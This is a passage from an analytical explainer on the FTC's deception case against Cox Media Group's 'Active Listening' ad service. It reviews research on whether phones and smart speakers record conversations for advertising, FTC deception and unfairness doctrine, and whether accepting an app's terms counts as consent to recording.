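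The researchers also examined the larger messages by hand, in case an app had disguised a recording. More than 99.8% of the messages were no bigger than 100 KB. Sixteen minutes of speech, compressed at the rate used above, would take up about 1.9 MB, so an app would have had difficulty hiding it in a single message. An app could have split the recording into ten-second pieces of 20 KB each, but the search would still have caught them if they were ordinary audio files. A list of fifty keywords would have been small enough to fit in almost any message.

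The researchers acknowledged other gaps in the study. They did not examine what apps did in the background, where secret recording would be most useful. Random tapping could not get past a login screen, so they saw little of any app that required an account. They also tested only Android, in versions that are now about a decade old. The study is good evidence that Android apps did not commonly send recordings in 2017 and 2018, but weaker evidence about today's phones.

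Journalists have run smaller tests. CBS News and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, monitored a phone's outgoing traffic while people spoke commercially valuable words near it, and saw nothing going to companies that might harvest audio. Mobile Dev Memo reports that a BBC test reached the same conclusion. These tests were closer than random tapping to the situation people complain about, but they covered few phones, and a short list of keywords would also have been hard to spot in the traffic.

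### Tests on smart speakers

Smart speakers do record people by accident. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues studied this in *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020) by playing television to the speakers. In an early round, they played 125 hours of 12 Netflix shows, according to Tech Brew's *Study Shows Frequency of Accidental Smart Speakers Activations* (2020). Apple's HomePod and a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant activated most often. Gizmodo's *Unplug Your Smart Speakers While You’re Working From Home* reported an early result of 1.5 to 19 accidental activations a day. Dubois and colleagues later improved their analysis and replaced those findings, so the range is only a rough guide.

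*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* was a more systematic study. The researchers played television shows, news and other audio to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. They also used a pronouncing dictionary to search for phrases that might activate the speakers by accident. They scored each phrase by how many sounds would have to change to turn it into the wake word, with changes between similar sounds counting for less. Altogether they found hundreds of accidental triggers. In earlier work, devices had recognized "cocaine noodles" as "OK Google".

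A false activation can intrude on someone's privacy by sending a private remark to a company's servers, but it would be a poor way to collect market research. At the early figure of 19 activations a day, and assuming each recording lasted ten seconds, a speaker would capture about three minutes of sound in 24 hours, whereas MindSift had promised near-complete coverage. Sounds resembling the word "Alexa" would trigger the recordings, whether or not the conversation was of interest to an air-conditioning company.

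The clearest evidence linking smart speakers to advertising concerns commands that people give on purpose. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, set up nine Amazon Echo speakers, each with its own account. They gave each speaker a fictional owner with one interest, such as fashion, pets or cars. For each owner, they installed 50 popular skills, the Echo's equivalent of apps, and spoke the skills' commands aloud. A tenth account, the control, used no skills. The researchers then visited popular websites from each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an ad.

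Installing the skills made no clear difference to advertisers' bids, but after the skills were used, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid for the pet owner was about five times the control's. Advertisers sometimes bid up to 30 times the control's average, the figure given in the paper's summary, but those bids were extreme cases from the health and fitness account, whose bids overall were not significantly higher. Amazon's own records also listed advertising interests for three of the accounts, and some clearly fit the account, such as fashion and beauty for the fashion enthusiast.

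Iqbal and colleagues concluded that Amazon used, at least, records of which Alexa skills people had used. They noted that the company did not directly target ads with voice recordings, although it had patented the idea. The study did not test whether Alexa used conversations it overheard.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, tested the three main voice assistants with 24,530 spoken queries over 20 months. They created new accounts, asked each assistant questions that suited an invented person, and checked which labels the companies attached to the accounts. With Alexa, commands such as adding a product to a shopping list always produced the expected interest label, after about eight days on average, but general questions on the same subjects produced none.

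Google had labeled the owners of 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners without children before anyone used the accounts. Questions to Google Assistant changed some of these demographic labels. For instance, eight of ten accounts used to ask a renter's questions came to have the label "Renters". The researchers found no sign that voice questions led Google to record interests that advertisers could target, such as cars. Typed searches changed labels in about two days on average, compared with 18 for spoken ones. Siri produced no labels.

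The companies may hold data that their disclosures leave out, so the study cannot prove that Apple makes no use of Siri queries. The Alexa result is still hard to reconcile with CMG's account, because if Amazon assigned no interest after someone asked Alexa directly about a subject, it seems unlikely that it assigned interests from overheard conversations.

### Audio beacons and the assistant lawsuits

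The closest real precedent for CMG's claims is SilverPush, an advertising company that used phone microphones to track what people watched. It placed audio beacons, coded tones too high for people to hear, in television ads. Its software, hidden inside ordinary phone apps, turned on the microphone and recognised the tones, so the company could compile a log of what had been on while the phone was nearby.

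SilverPush reportedly said that the system was in use in India but not in the US. The FTC found SilverPush's code in at least a dozen Android apps and in 2016 warned their developers not to use it without people's knowledge, according to MediaPost. Pan and colleagues report that other researchers later found 234 apps on Google Play that constantly listened for such beacons. Some could do so while the phone was locked and in a pocket, and Kröger and Raschke add that some were for children.

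This technology shows that advertising software has listened through microphones, often without properly telling the user, and has passed the app stores' checks. However, the software only had to recognise a coded tone that advertisers had planted, which is much easier than identifying a potential customer from ordinary conversation. Researchers also found the software in hundreds of apps, which suggests that a widespread scheme would be difficult to hide for long.

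Lawsuits over voice assistants are another common source of the belief. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations when activated by accident and that Apple had disclosed them to third parties. Two plaintiffs said they had seen ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after mentioning them aloud. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar allegations about Google Assistant, including that Google had used accidental recordings to target ads.

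Both companies denied wrongdoing, and neither case reached a trial on whether recordings had affected any ads. The speaker experiments give good support to the allegation that assistants record by accident. For the allegation about ads, the plaintiffs relied largely on the same evidence most people have, their own experience of seeing the ads.

### Why ads seem to follow conversations

People do see ads for things they have just talked about. Kröger and Raschke cite a survey in which one in five Australians reported it, and the market research company Forrester said that at least 20 of its employees had experienced it. These figures don't measure how many people believe that phones listen, because some people who notice such an ad may put it down to chance, and some who believe the theory may never have had the experience.

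Often a person's interest in a product leads to both the conversation and the ad. A woman whose air conditioner is failing complains about it at dinner. She has also looked up the noise it makes, read about repair costs and visited a hardware store's website. An advertiser targets her based on those visits, and the ad arrives soon after the conversation. She remembers the complaint because she said it aloud, while the searches took only a few seconds of typing. Mobile Dev Memo makes this argument in statistical terms, calling the person's interest a confounder, something that causes two events and makes one look like the cause of the other.

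Many people insist that they never searched for a product they saw advertised, but they may have seen the ad because of somebody else. Advertising companies link devices through shared logins, browsing patterns and internet addresses, and the phones in one home usually share an address. If a husband searches for kayaks and then mentions them to his wife, she can get a kayak ad without having searched for one herself. *Is your phone listening to your conversations?* (2026), a news explainer from Ghana, notes that friends who spend time together may see similar ads for related reasons. Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You?* (2026) lists location and purchases among the other ordinary data that advertisers use.

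An ad can also come before the conversation that seems to have prompted it. Someone may scroll past an ad for a holiday resort without really noticing it, mention the resort the next day, and be startled when the ad appears again.

Memory and chance can also make it seem that a device is listening. People ignore most ads but notice one on a subject they have just discussed, an effect known as the frequency illusion. Someone might ignore 19 kayak ads in a day, then notice the twentieth after talking to a friend about kayaks. Chance also produces more matches between ads and conversations than most people expect. Suppose someone sees 100 ads a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something that person said in the past few hours. That would produce about 36 matches a year without any targeting.

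Mobile Dev Memo also argues that overheard speech would be worth less to advertisers than the data they already have. A search for "air conditioner repair" is a clear sign that someone wants to buy, whereas the same words in a conversation may be part of a joke or a story about a neighbor. The argument seems right for large platforms with detailed records of searches and purchases. It is less convincing as a reason why nobody would want overheard speech, since CMG sold small businesses a service by promising it.

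### What the FTC's allegations add

Before the settlement, CMG's slides were the closest thing to documentary evidence that someone was selling ads based on overheard conversations. The FTC had the power to demand internal documents, so its allegation that the service used no voice data carries more weight than the views of people who had seen only the sales material. If the agency is right, the slides are not evidence that phones listen.

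The FTC's allegations concern only three companies. Its complaints do not address what Apple, Google, Amazon or Meta do with microphones, and the FTC did not have to find that out to bring its case. Pixel Envy's *FTC Settles With Cox Media Group and Two Others*, a post on a technology blog, concluded that the settlement shows "this whole audio-based-ad-targeting narrative is nonsense". The case does not establish that, because one seller's false claim does not prove that nobody else has the technology.

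The case offers modest evidence that firms the size of CMG and its suppliers could not readily buy recordings or transcripts of household conversations in 2023. Their customers were willing to pay for voice data, so they had a strong reason to buy it if it was available at a reasonable price, but according to the FTC they bought email lists instead. A large platform could still, in principle, collect such data for its own use without offering it for sale.

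## Why the sales claims counted as deception

The FTC's case depended on what CMG told the businesses that bought Active Listening, what those businesses received, and whether the difference was likely to matter to them.

Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) gave its own definition in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressional committee. Under this definition, a company deceives when it says, omits or does something likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice or use of a product.

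Before 1983, the FTC needed to show only that a claim had a "capacity to deceive", according to Core2Learn's *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a textbook chapter. Critics thought the new wording would make deception harder to prove, and two commissioners dissented from the policy statement. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) still applied essentially the 1983 test in *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc*, a case against a company that sold fuel credit cards to businesses. The ruling came from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers CMG's home state of Georgia.

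### The three claims in Count I

The complaint against CMG makes one charge, Count I, covering three representations. The FTC alleges that CMG told buyers that the service used voice data from smart devices, that the people recorded had consented, and that the lists contained only people in the area the business had chosen. Any one of these representations would be a violation if it met the test for deception.

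CMG made the voice claim expressly, so there is little room to argue about what it meant. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to spend money advertising a feature it thinks buyers don't care about. It also presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics are material. Listening was as central to Active Listening as cooling on hot, humid days was to the air conditioners in a 1970s case about Fedders. The judge who first heard the evidence in that case called such cooling the product's "raison d'etre".

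The FTC treats the product's name as part of the claim, alleging that CMG misled buyers "including through the use of the service name". The FTC judges an advertisement as a whole, or, in the words of a court it quotes, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". By itself, "active listening" could mean paying close attention to someone, as it does among counselors, but next to claims about microphones it had a literal meaning. An explanation can sometimes make a misleading name acceptable. In 1976 an appeals court rejected the FTC's view that no added wording could do this for the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". But CMG's explanations reinforced the literal meaning of the name.

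The claim about consent is odder, because nobody could have consented to a use of voice data that never took place. The FTC simply alleges that CMG had no such consent. CMG's claim was material even though there were no recordings, because some buyers had asked whether the service was lawful. A business owner who worried about secretly recording people at home might not have bought the service without the assurance that those people had opted in.

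The FTC had to read slightly more into CMG's words for the location claim. It alleges that CMG promised lists of people "solely" in the chosen area, but the sales passages it quotes do not use that word. The FTC can infer an implied claim from the wording and setting of an advertisement, and this inference is easy to defend. CMG sold "exclusive" territories and charged more for a larger radius, so a buyer would naturally have understood the radius as a limit on who would be on the list. The pricing is also good evidence that location was material.

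### Whether it was reasonable to believe CMG

Sellers are not responsible for every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, the FTC gave the example of a baker outside Denmark, who can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark. CMG might have argued that believing phones listen to people was a similar mistake, especially since some of its own prospective customers were doubtful.

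That argument would probably have failed. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and CMG gave its staff answers designed to overcome customers' doubts. A claim can also be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable buyers. The belief was also common. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), a law-firm commentary, describes it as the subject new acquaintances raise most often with its author. The commentary attributes the belief partly to technology companies' marketing themselves as all-knowing for more than two decades.

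When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond to the sales pitch. It would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors, for example, by what doctors know. CMG sold to local businesses, and the owner of an air-conditioning company has no special reason to understand how advertising data moves between companies, though a professional media buyer might have been expected to ask harder questions.

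The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. An Active Listening territory, by contrast, cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, and buyers could not see where the names on their lists came from.

### Why businesses count as consumers

The FTC's protection of consumers has covered business customers as well as household shoppers for decades. In 1975 it acted against Spiegel, a mail-order retailer that had sued customers over small debts in courts far from where they lived, and the decision counted "small companies" among those affected. A 1986 order against the pest-control company Orkin also covered business customers.

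In 2008, a court ruled directly for the first time on whether businesses can be consumers under the FTC Act, in a case somewhat like CMG's. *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (Cole, 2008) concerned a scheme by NorVergence, which rented small businesses a "MATRIX" box. Its salespeople said the box's proprietary technology would cut phone and internet bills, typically by 30%. The FTC alleged that the box was standard equipment that cost NorVergence $270 to $1,300, while the rental agreements could run as high as $120,000 over five years. IFC, a finance company that had bought about 800 of the agreements, argued that businesses could not be consumers under the Act.

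Cole, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, disagreed. Congress had limited "consumer" to household buyers in other laws, but had put no such limit in the FTC Act. IFC made the fair point that some of the FTC's own rules defined consumers as individuals buying for household use. Cole thought the agency could use a narrower definition for a particular problem without giving up the broader one.

Part of this reasoning is out of date because Cole relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court ended in June 2024. Under that doctrine, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The ANA (2024), an advertisers' trade association, expected the ruling to matter more for new legal theories than for the FTC's traditional work. Cole also examined the text and history of the Act, and that part of the decision does not depend on deference.

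Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* reports that only a handful of district court cases have tested the FTC's position and that all of them seem to support it. The Eleventh Circuit applied the deception test to Corpay's customers, 90% to 95% of which were small and medium-sized businesses. Corpay did not dispute the general legal standard, so the court did not need to settle what "consumer" means. Corpay did argue that its customers were too sophisticated to be misled, but it based this on a few large clients such as Coca-Cola and FedEx, and the court rejected the argument.

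The wording of Section 5 would also have been a problem for this defense. It bans deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" without specifying whom they must target. The word "consumers" appears in the Act's separate test for unfairness.

### Intent and the vendor's materials

CMG says it relied on its vendor's materials, but that is not a defense to Count I even if true. As Rosenbaum wrote in the Corpay case, a practice can be deceptive without proof of intent. The FTC therefore did not allege in its complaint that CMG knew its claims were false.

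The rule covers honest mistakes because they mislead buyers as much as lies do. Someone who pays $100 a day for voice data and receives an email list loses the same amount whether or not the seller lied. An FTC order is also meant mainly to stop the practice, which is necessary however the practice began.

The claims therefore counted as deception whatever CMG's marketers believed. Willison (2026), in *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay*, suspects that the marketers got carried away with their own metaphor for ordinary ad targeting, which would make them careless rather than dishonest.

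The closest precedent for CMG's position is the Seventh Circuit's *Porter & Dietsch, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), which concerned a weight-loss tablet called X-11. Pay'n Save, a retail chain, ran the supplier's advertisements under its own name. Nothing in the record indicated that the chain knew the claims were false or unsupported, according to the opinion on Justia. The FTC's order covered the chain anyway, and the court upheld the agency's decision. The comparison is imperfect because the FTC Act separately bans false advertisements for drugs. But CMG was more involved than Pay'n Save, since it also coached salespeople and answered customers' objections.

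The FTC expects sellers to ask for evidence even when they cannot test a product themselves. *Rules of the Road*, the agency's guide to advertising law, advises catalog sellers to request material that backs up a manufacturer's claims rather than repeat them. CMG could have asked MindSift which apps supplied the audio and how MindSift connected a voice to an email address, and its customers' doubts gave it good reason to ask. No public record shows whether it did.

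Knowledge does matter for some purposes. If a seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material. The FTC must also prove knowledge to hold an executive personally liable. In the Corpay case, the court found the company liable for its "Fuel Only" advertisements but sent the same charge against its chief executive back to the lower court, because the FTC had not established that he had "some knowledge" of the conduct. The complaint against CMG names no executive as a defendant.

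### Boasts, missing evidence, unfairness and fraud

CMG's website also promised advertisements that would make people think "wow, they must be a mind reader". This is puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally doesn't challenge it. The agency also focuses less on matters of taste, such as a claim that a cola "tastes great". CMG's description of its service as "great for marketing" is close to such an opinion.

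CMG wrote that its technology might seem like black magic, "but it's not-it's AI". No buyer would have believed the service used magic, but "it's AI" is a factual claim about how it worked. Kelley Drye's *FTC Says "Listening" Service Was All Talk*, a law-firm summary, notes that the service was neither magic nor AI, according to the FTC.

A boast can also make a factual claim more convincing. The FTC once brought a case against a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The company said this was puffery, but the FTC concluded that, alongside grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, the phrase would lead people to believe the antenna was better than others. "Mind reader" probably worked in a similar way, since it appeared in a passage about analyzing microphone data, but Count I does not depend on that phrase.

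The FTC can also act against a claim made without a reasonable basis, even if it cannot show that the claim is false, on the theory that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. If CMG had trusted MindSift and never looked at any data, it might have been open to this charge even if the voice data had been real. The FTC instead alleged that the claims were false or misleading, which is harder to prove but gives buyers more information about what they received.

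The FTC can prove that a practice is unfair without showing that anyone made a misleading statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In the Corpay case, the agency challenged the company's advertising as deceptive and the fees it had added to customers' bills without their informed consent as unfair. CMG's buyers could have avoided their loss if they had known the truth, so deception was the natural charge. Charging deception also meant that the FTC did not have to weigh any benefits of the email lists.

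Common-law fraud, the claim a customer might bring in an ordinary lawsuit, is usually harder to prove than deception. The customer would typically have to show that CMG knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that CMG intended the customer to rely on it. The customer would also have to show that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. CMG's account of its vendor would be a serious defense to such a lawsuit but is a poor one under Section 5.

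### Harder cases

The sales claims might still have been deceptive even if Active Listening had used a little voice data. CMG came close to saying it did in December 2023, when it attributed some of the underlying data to voice. In the case over Corpay's "Fuel Only" cards, the company's own expert found that only 3% of transactions on the cards were for something other than fuel. The court still held that the "Fuel Only" claim was false, because Corpay had promised a restriction that it could not enforce.

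"Only" is an absolute word, but a company could truthfully say that it "uses voice data" if it used any. The FTC would then consider the overall impression the claim gave. If 1% of the names on a list came from voice data, the claim would still have misled a buyer who expected a list of people who had talked about needing the product. In an older case about Geritol, a tonic sold for tiredness, the FTC considered it material that the product helped only the small minority whose tiredness came from a lack of iron. A seller who disclosed that 1% of the names came from voice data would not have misled anyone about the source, but would have had difficulty charging $100 a day.

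The FTC accepts buyers' preferences without asking whether the product they wanted was objectively better, so CMG's claims could be deceptive even if the list brought in as many customers as promised. The deception is harder to see in that case, because an air-conditioning company presumably wants sales and may not care whether they come from microphones or a mailing list. The FTC's authority for this approach is *Algoma Lumber*, a 1934 Supreme Court case about companies that sold one kind of pine under the name of another. As Cole noted, the court refused to balance a financial gain against "a misrepresentation of the thing supplied". Courts have also held that satisfied customers are no defense, citing precedents such as the Seventh Circuit's *Erickson v. FTC* (1959), about baldness treatments.

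CMG could still have tried to prove that buyers did not care how the service worked, because a company may present evidence against the presumption that a claim is material. A survey showing that buyers would have paid the same for an email list would have helped. But such a result seems unlikely, because CMG had made listening the main selling point and named the product after it. Good sales from the ads would be more relevant to how much money a buyer had lost than to whether the claim was material.

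A third buyer might have disbelieved the pitch but bought the service anyway because CMG had run good radio campaigns for their business. CMG would not have deceived this buyer, but it could still be liable because the test is whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable buyers. The FTC need not prove that the claim misled any particular buyer or, according to Fair's (2019) outline of FTC advertising law, that it caused actual injury.

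Cole's decision is less clear on this point because it requires the FTC to prove reasonable and harmful reliance. Rosenbaum's opinion is better authority because it comes from an appeals court, is much more recent, and rejects the idea that actual deception is necessary, in line with the FTC's 1983 statement.

By 2024, a careful buyer could also have read news reports about Active Listening, or CMG's public statement that its businesses did not listen to conversations. That would not necessarily have protected CMG, because the FTC holds that a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive claim may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

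### Who was harmed

One objection to the case is that if CMG recorded no one, its false claims did not invade the privacy of the families it said it overheard. It can then seem strange to penalize the company for not listening to them.

The objection is right about the families, but the FTC alleged injury only to the businesses that paid for one thing and received another. In its 1983 statement, the agency treated injury and materiality as the same idea, reasoning that buyers who would probably have chosen differently without the deception were probably injured. CMG would not have been better off if the service had worked as advertised, because the FTC also regards collecting voice data without adequate consent as illegal.

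Competitors may have lost business too. A local newspaper or an honest marketing firm could not match an offer to identify customers from their conversations. Section 5 was originally meant to protect such firms, and it banned only unfair methods of competition until Congress added deceptive practices in 1938. The FTC brought no charge on behalf of CMG's competitors.

Some commentators think the claims also harmed public understanding. Pixel Envy argues that the three companies fed a conspiracy theory about microphones and so made it harder to discuss sensibly how advertisers really track people. On this view, the email lists deserve more attention than the imaginary recordings. Advertising Law Updates similarly describes the case as an extension of the industry's existing "mythmaking".

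The argument is plausible, since CMG was an established media company and its slides seemed to confirm what many people already suspected. But that suspicion was widespread years before CMG began selling the service in 2023, and neither commentary gives evidence of how many people the claims persuaded. This harm also falls outside Count I, which concerns what CMG told prospective customers.

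## Whether accepting an app's terms is consent to be recorded

CMG told buyers that the people it overheard had "opted in", which means agreeing to a particular practice by taking a positive step, such as ticking an empty box. As evidence, CMG pointed to clickthrough terms, the terms of service that people must accept before they can use an app or a new device. To win on this point, the FTC had to show only that CMG had misled its customers about what people had agreed to. The FTC also answered the separate question of whether accepting an app's terms could ever authorise a company to record conversations for advertising, though mostly outside the formal papers.

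### Consent to recordings that nobody made

People can consent to something that never happens, as when a patient signs a form for an operation that the surgeon later cancels. A claim about consent concerns what people were asked and how they answered, so it can be false even if no recording was made. The FTC alleges that CMG "did not obtain consent from consumers" to collect or use voice data for marketing.

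CMG could have replied that app and device makers had obtained consent on its behalf. If accepting an app's terms amounted to agreeing to this use of speech, CMG could defensibly have described almost anyone with a phone as "opted in". The broader question about terms affects the deception charge only in this way. Even then, CMG would have needed terms that covered its service, and it does not appear to have shown buyers any.

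MindSift made a stronger claim than CMG's "opted in". According to the FTC, it gave CMG a line for customers stating that all its data came "exclusively from users who have explicitly opted in". But the FTC also quotes MindSift's explanation of how people opted in, which begins "You may not realize it", and people cannot explicitly agree to something without realising it.

MindSift's statement about "all data" would also have applied to the email addresses, which buyers did receive. The FTC charged the companies only over consent to the use of voice data. Its complaints do not cover whether the people on the email lists had agreed to have their addresses sold.

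### The argument from app terms

CMG said on its website that it was "totally legal" for devices to listen to people. Its explanation, as quoted by 404 Media, was that consumers "usually give consent" when they accept the terms of an app or a software update. The word "usually" implies that some people do not give consent.

People do accept an app's terms, but each later step in the argument for consent is doubtful: that the terms let the app use the microphone, that the app may therefore listen to conversations, and that companies may therefore use those conversations to choose ads.

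The FTC objects to treating acceptance of an app's terms as consent because acceptance is mandatory. Someone who has just paid for a television and must press "accept" to watch it has expressed no view about being recorded. In privacy cases, the FTC asks whether the person knew about a particular practice and agreed to it. The companies' best reply would have been that American courts regularly enforce clickthrough contracts, including clauses that hardly anyone reads. But those courts ask whether the person agreed to be bound by the document, and a contract can be binding even if the person didn't know about a particular practice or agree to it.

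The FTC had already taken this view in 2009, when it accused Sears of deception over software that tracked nearly everything participating customers did online. Sears had disclosed the full extent of the tracking, but only deep in a long licence agreement.

CMG told customers that app terms "include allowing them to access your microphone". But letting an app use the microphone is not the same as agreeing to be recorded in the background. The FTC describes the supposed consent as "buried" in the terms.

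The largest gap is between using a microphone and selling advertising based on what it picks up. In its May 2026 press release, the FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent "for such an invasive service" or for using voice data from inside people's homes. It did not say that terms of service can never authorise anything. Advertising Law Updates sensibly concludes that companies need more specific and conspicuous consent as their data collection becomes more invasive. It calls the consent issue "incidental but instructive", which is fair, since the FTC could have won its case on the voice claim alone.

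### Televisions, shopping apps and location data

The FTC's 2017 action against the television maker Vizio is a close comparison because it also concerned a device in the home. Starting in 2014, Vizio's smart televisions identified what was on the screen second by second by matching a selection of pixels to a database of programs. According to the FTC, they collected as many as 100 billion data points a day. Vizio sold the viewing histories to advertisers and others. It also gave the televisions' internet addresses to data companies, which matched them to households.

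Vizio told customers that its "Smart Interactivity" setting "enables program offers and suggestions". The FTC alleged that this description did not tell people about the tracking, and that the setting did not provide the offers and suggestions. Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million, about 20 cents for each of the 11 million televisions involved.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017) required Vizio to tell people what viewing data it would collect, what it would share and why, "separate and apart from" any privacy policy or terms of use. Vizio then had to obtain their express consent. It also had to destroy most of the data it had collected before March 2016. CMG's argument that people consented by accepting an app's terms would have failed the order's disclosure and consent requirements.

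According to the FTC, InMarket, an advertising company, got people's permission to use their location for one purpose and then used it for another. It ran a shopping rewards app, CheckPoints, and a shopping list app, ListEase, and supplied code that collected location data through hundreds of other companies' apps. The FTC said that when InMarket asked users of its own apps for their location, it mentioned reward points or reminders about items on a list, but not that it would combine the location with other data to target ads.

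HIPAA Journal reported that InMarket had disclosed the advertising in its privacy policy, but that its consent screen did not link to that passage. The FTC still treated the consent as inadequate. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that commented on the settlement, lists unfair collection and use of location data among the charges. The final order, which the FTC (2024) announced that May, barred InMarket from selling or sharing precise location data and required it to give people an easy way to withdraw consent.

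Telling users about advertising is not always enough either. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FTC considered consent inadequate when X-Mode, another location-data company, told users of its apps about advertising but not about sales to government contractors.

The 2023 case over Amazon's Alexa is the only one of these actions that concerned voice recordings. The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. Amazon had told users they could delete recordings, but it allegedly kept written transcripts in some of its databases after parents asked for deletion. Amazon denied breaking the law and agreed to pay $25 million. The order required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The dispute was mainly about how long Amazon kept the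 recordings, so it offers limited guidance on permission to record. But it shows that the FTC does not treat speaking to a device as agreement to everything the company later does with the recording.

The most recent case involves Kochava, a data broker in Idaho. It is also the closest to CMG's supposed position, because most of the people in Kochava's files had never dealt with the company. The FTC alleged that Kochava sold location data from 125 million phones and other devices a month, precise to within ten meters. According to the National Law Review (2026), the agency argued that people could not avoid the resulting harm because they did not know about the sales.

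Under the settlement's definition of consent, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a company must first tell the person what information it will collect and for what purposes. It must also link to a description of the kinds of companies that will receive the information and to a way to withdraw consent. All of this must be separate from the terms of service, and consent does not count if the screen's design undermines the person's choice.

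Kochava and its subsidiary may not sell location data tied to places such as clinics, churches and shelters unless a person they deal with directly has consented in this way and requested a service that needs the data. The requirement is less strict for data the subsidiary buys from suppliers. The subsidiary must confirm that people gave the fully defined form of consent "if available", or otherwise that they specifically consented to the collection, use and disclosure of the data.

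All five companies settled, so none of the cases produced a ruling on whether clickthrough terms are adequate consent. The FTC's demands are consistent across the cases, but a judge could still disagree with the agency.

### If the service had worked

The FTC also said in May 2026 that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting and using voice data without adequate consent "would itself violate Section 5". It did not say whether the violation would be deception or unfairness. Unfairness is the more natural reading, because the recording would itself be wrong even if CMG had told its business customers the truth.

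The FTC would have had to prove substantial injury, which is the hardest part of the test in privacy cases. Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the agency's original complaint against Kochava in 2023 because he did not consider the alleged intrusion severe enough. AdExchanger's *The FTC Refiles Its Location Tracking Lawsuit Against Kochava* reports that he wanted more "flesh on the bones". The FTC refiled, alleging that Kochava also sold names, ethnicities, political associations and records of app use, all of which a buyer could link to a particular person.

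This time Winmill let the case proceed. He held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury, even without later theft or harassment. He also relied on an earlier ruling that a minor harm can count as substantial if it affects enough people. At that stage he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, though Kochava strongly disputed them, so the decision establishes only that the theory is plausible.

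The theory fits household conversations well. Location data may show that someone visited a lawyer's office, but a conversation can reveal that the visit was about a divorce. Even if CMG had argued that seeing an ad for an air conditioner does little harm, it would still have had to address the recording of everything else said in the room. From CMG's list, a business would have learned which people had been discussing their debts or their health. The sales material would have made the injury harder to minimise, since MindSift boasted of capturing nearly every conversation before a purchase.

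Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chairman in 2017, gave grounds for a reasonable objection to this argument. She voted for the Vizio settlement but wrote separately that the agency needed to examine more rigorously what counts as substantial injury when the harm concerns personal information. In her view, the statute required more than a good policy reason for treating data as sensitive. But her doubts concerned television viewing, and the law has protected private conversations for much longer and more firmly.

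The FTC would also have had to show that people could not reasonably avoid the injury. CMG might have argued that anyone could refuse microphone access or delete the app, but people would have had to know which app was supplying the recordings, and CMG's sales material named only a few of its supposed sources. According to JD Supra's *Smart TV Manufacturer “Smarting” after $2.2 Million Privacy Enforcement*, the FTC argued in the Vizio case that people do not expect a television maker to track what they watch. They would have even less reason to expect a local television company to obtain recordings from their phones.

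Finally, the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. Active Listening might have helped small businesses find customers, and some people like relevant ads. But a company could have kept much of that benefit by asking permission clearly and recording only those who agreed. It would have lost the business of people who said no, but a court is unlikely to give that loss much weight. The FTC would probably have had a strong case against the service CMG described, and the main dispute would probably have been over the size of the injury.

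### What a press release and a consent order can settle

The statement about a working service appears in the FTC's press release, but not in its complaints against CMG, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works or in its official analysis of the CMG settlement. The FTC charged the companies only with deception, because it alleges that they recorded nobody.

Other companies' lawyers would be unwise to ignore an FTC press release, since it indicates how the agency is likely to act. But it does not bind courts or later commissioners. It also cannot add duties to the settlement, because the agreement 1010 Digital Works signed with the FTC rules out using any outside statement or interpretation to change the terms of the order.

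The consent orders legally bind only the companies they cover. The FTC Act sometimes lets the agency seek penalties from a company that knowingly repeats a practice the FTC has already condemned in an order against someone else. Congress excluded consent orders from that power, so another company that repeated CMG's practices would not face those penalties merely because it knew about the settlement.

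The orders prohibit the companies from misstating whether people have consented but do not require them to obtain consent. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that this implied a company could secretly collect conversations if it advertised the service accurately. It asked the FTC to require express consent and the deletion of data from MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. The FTC rejected both the inference and the request. It had imposed such terms on Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and on the maker of SpyFone, a phone-monitoring app, but it had accused those companies of actually collecting personal information illegally or in secret.

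The absence of recordings reasonably explains why the orders do not require deletion. It explains less convincingly why they do not require consent, because a promise to ask before recording anyone would have been very little burden to companies with no plans to record. The letter carries more authority than the press release because it came from the commission itself, but in it the commission denies only that the orders permit secret recording. The commission does not repeat there that a working service would have been illegal.

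### Wiretap law

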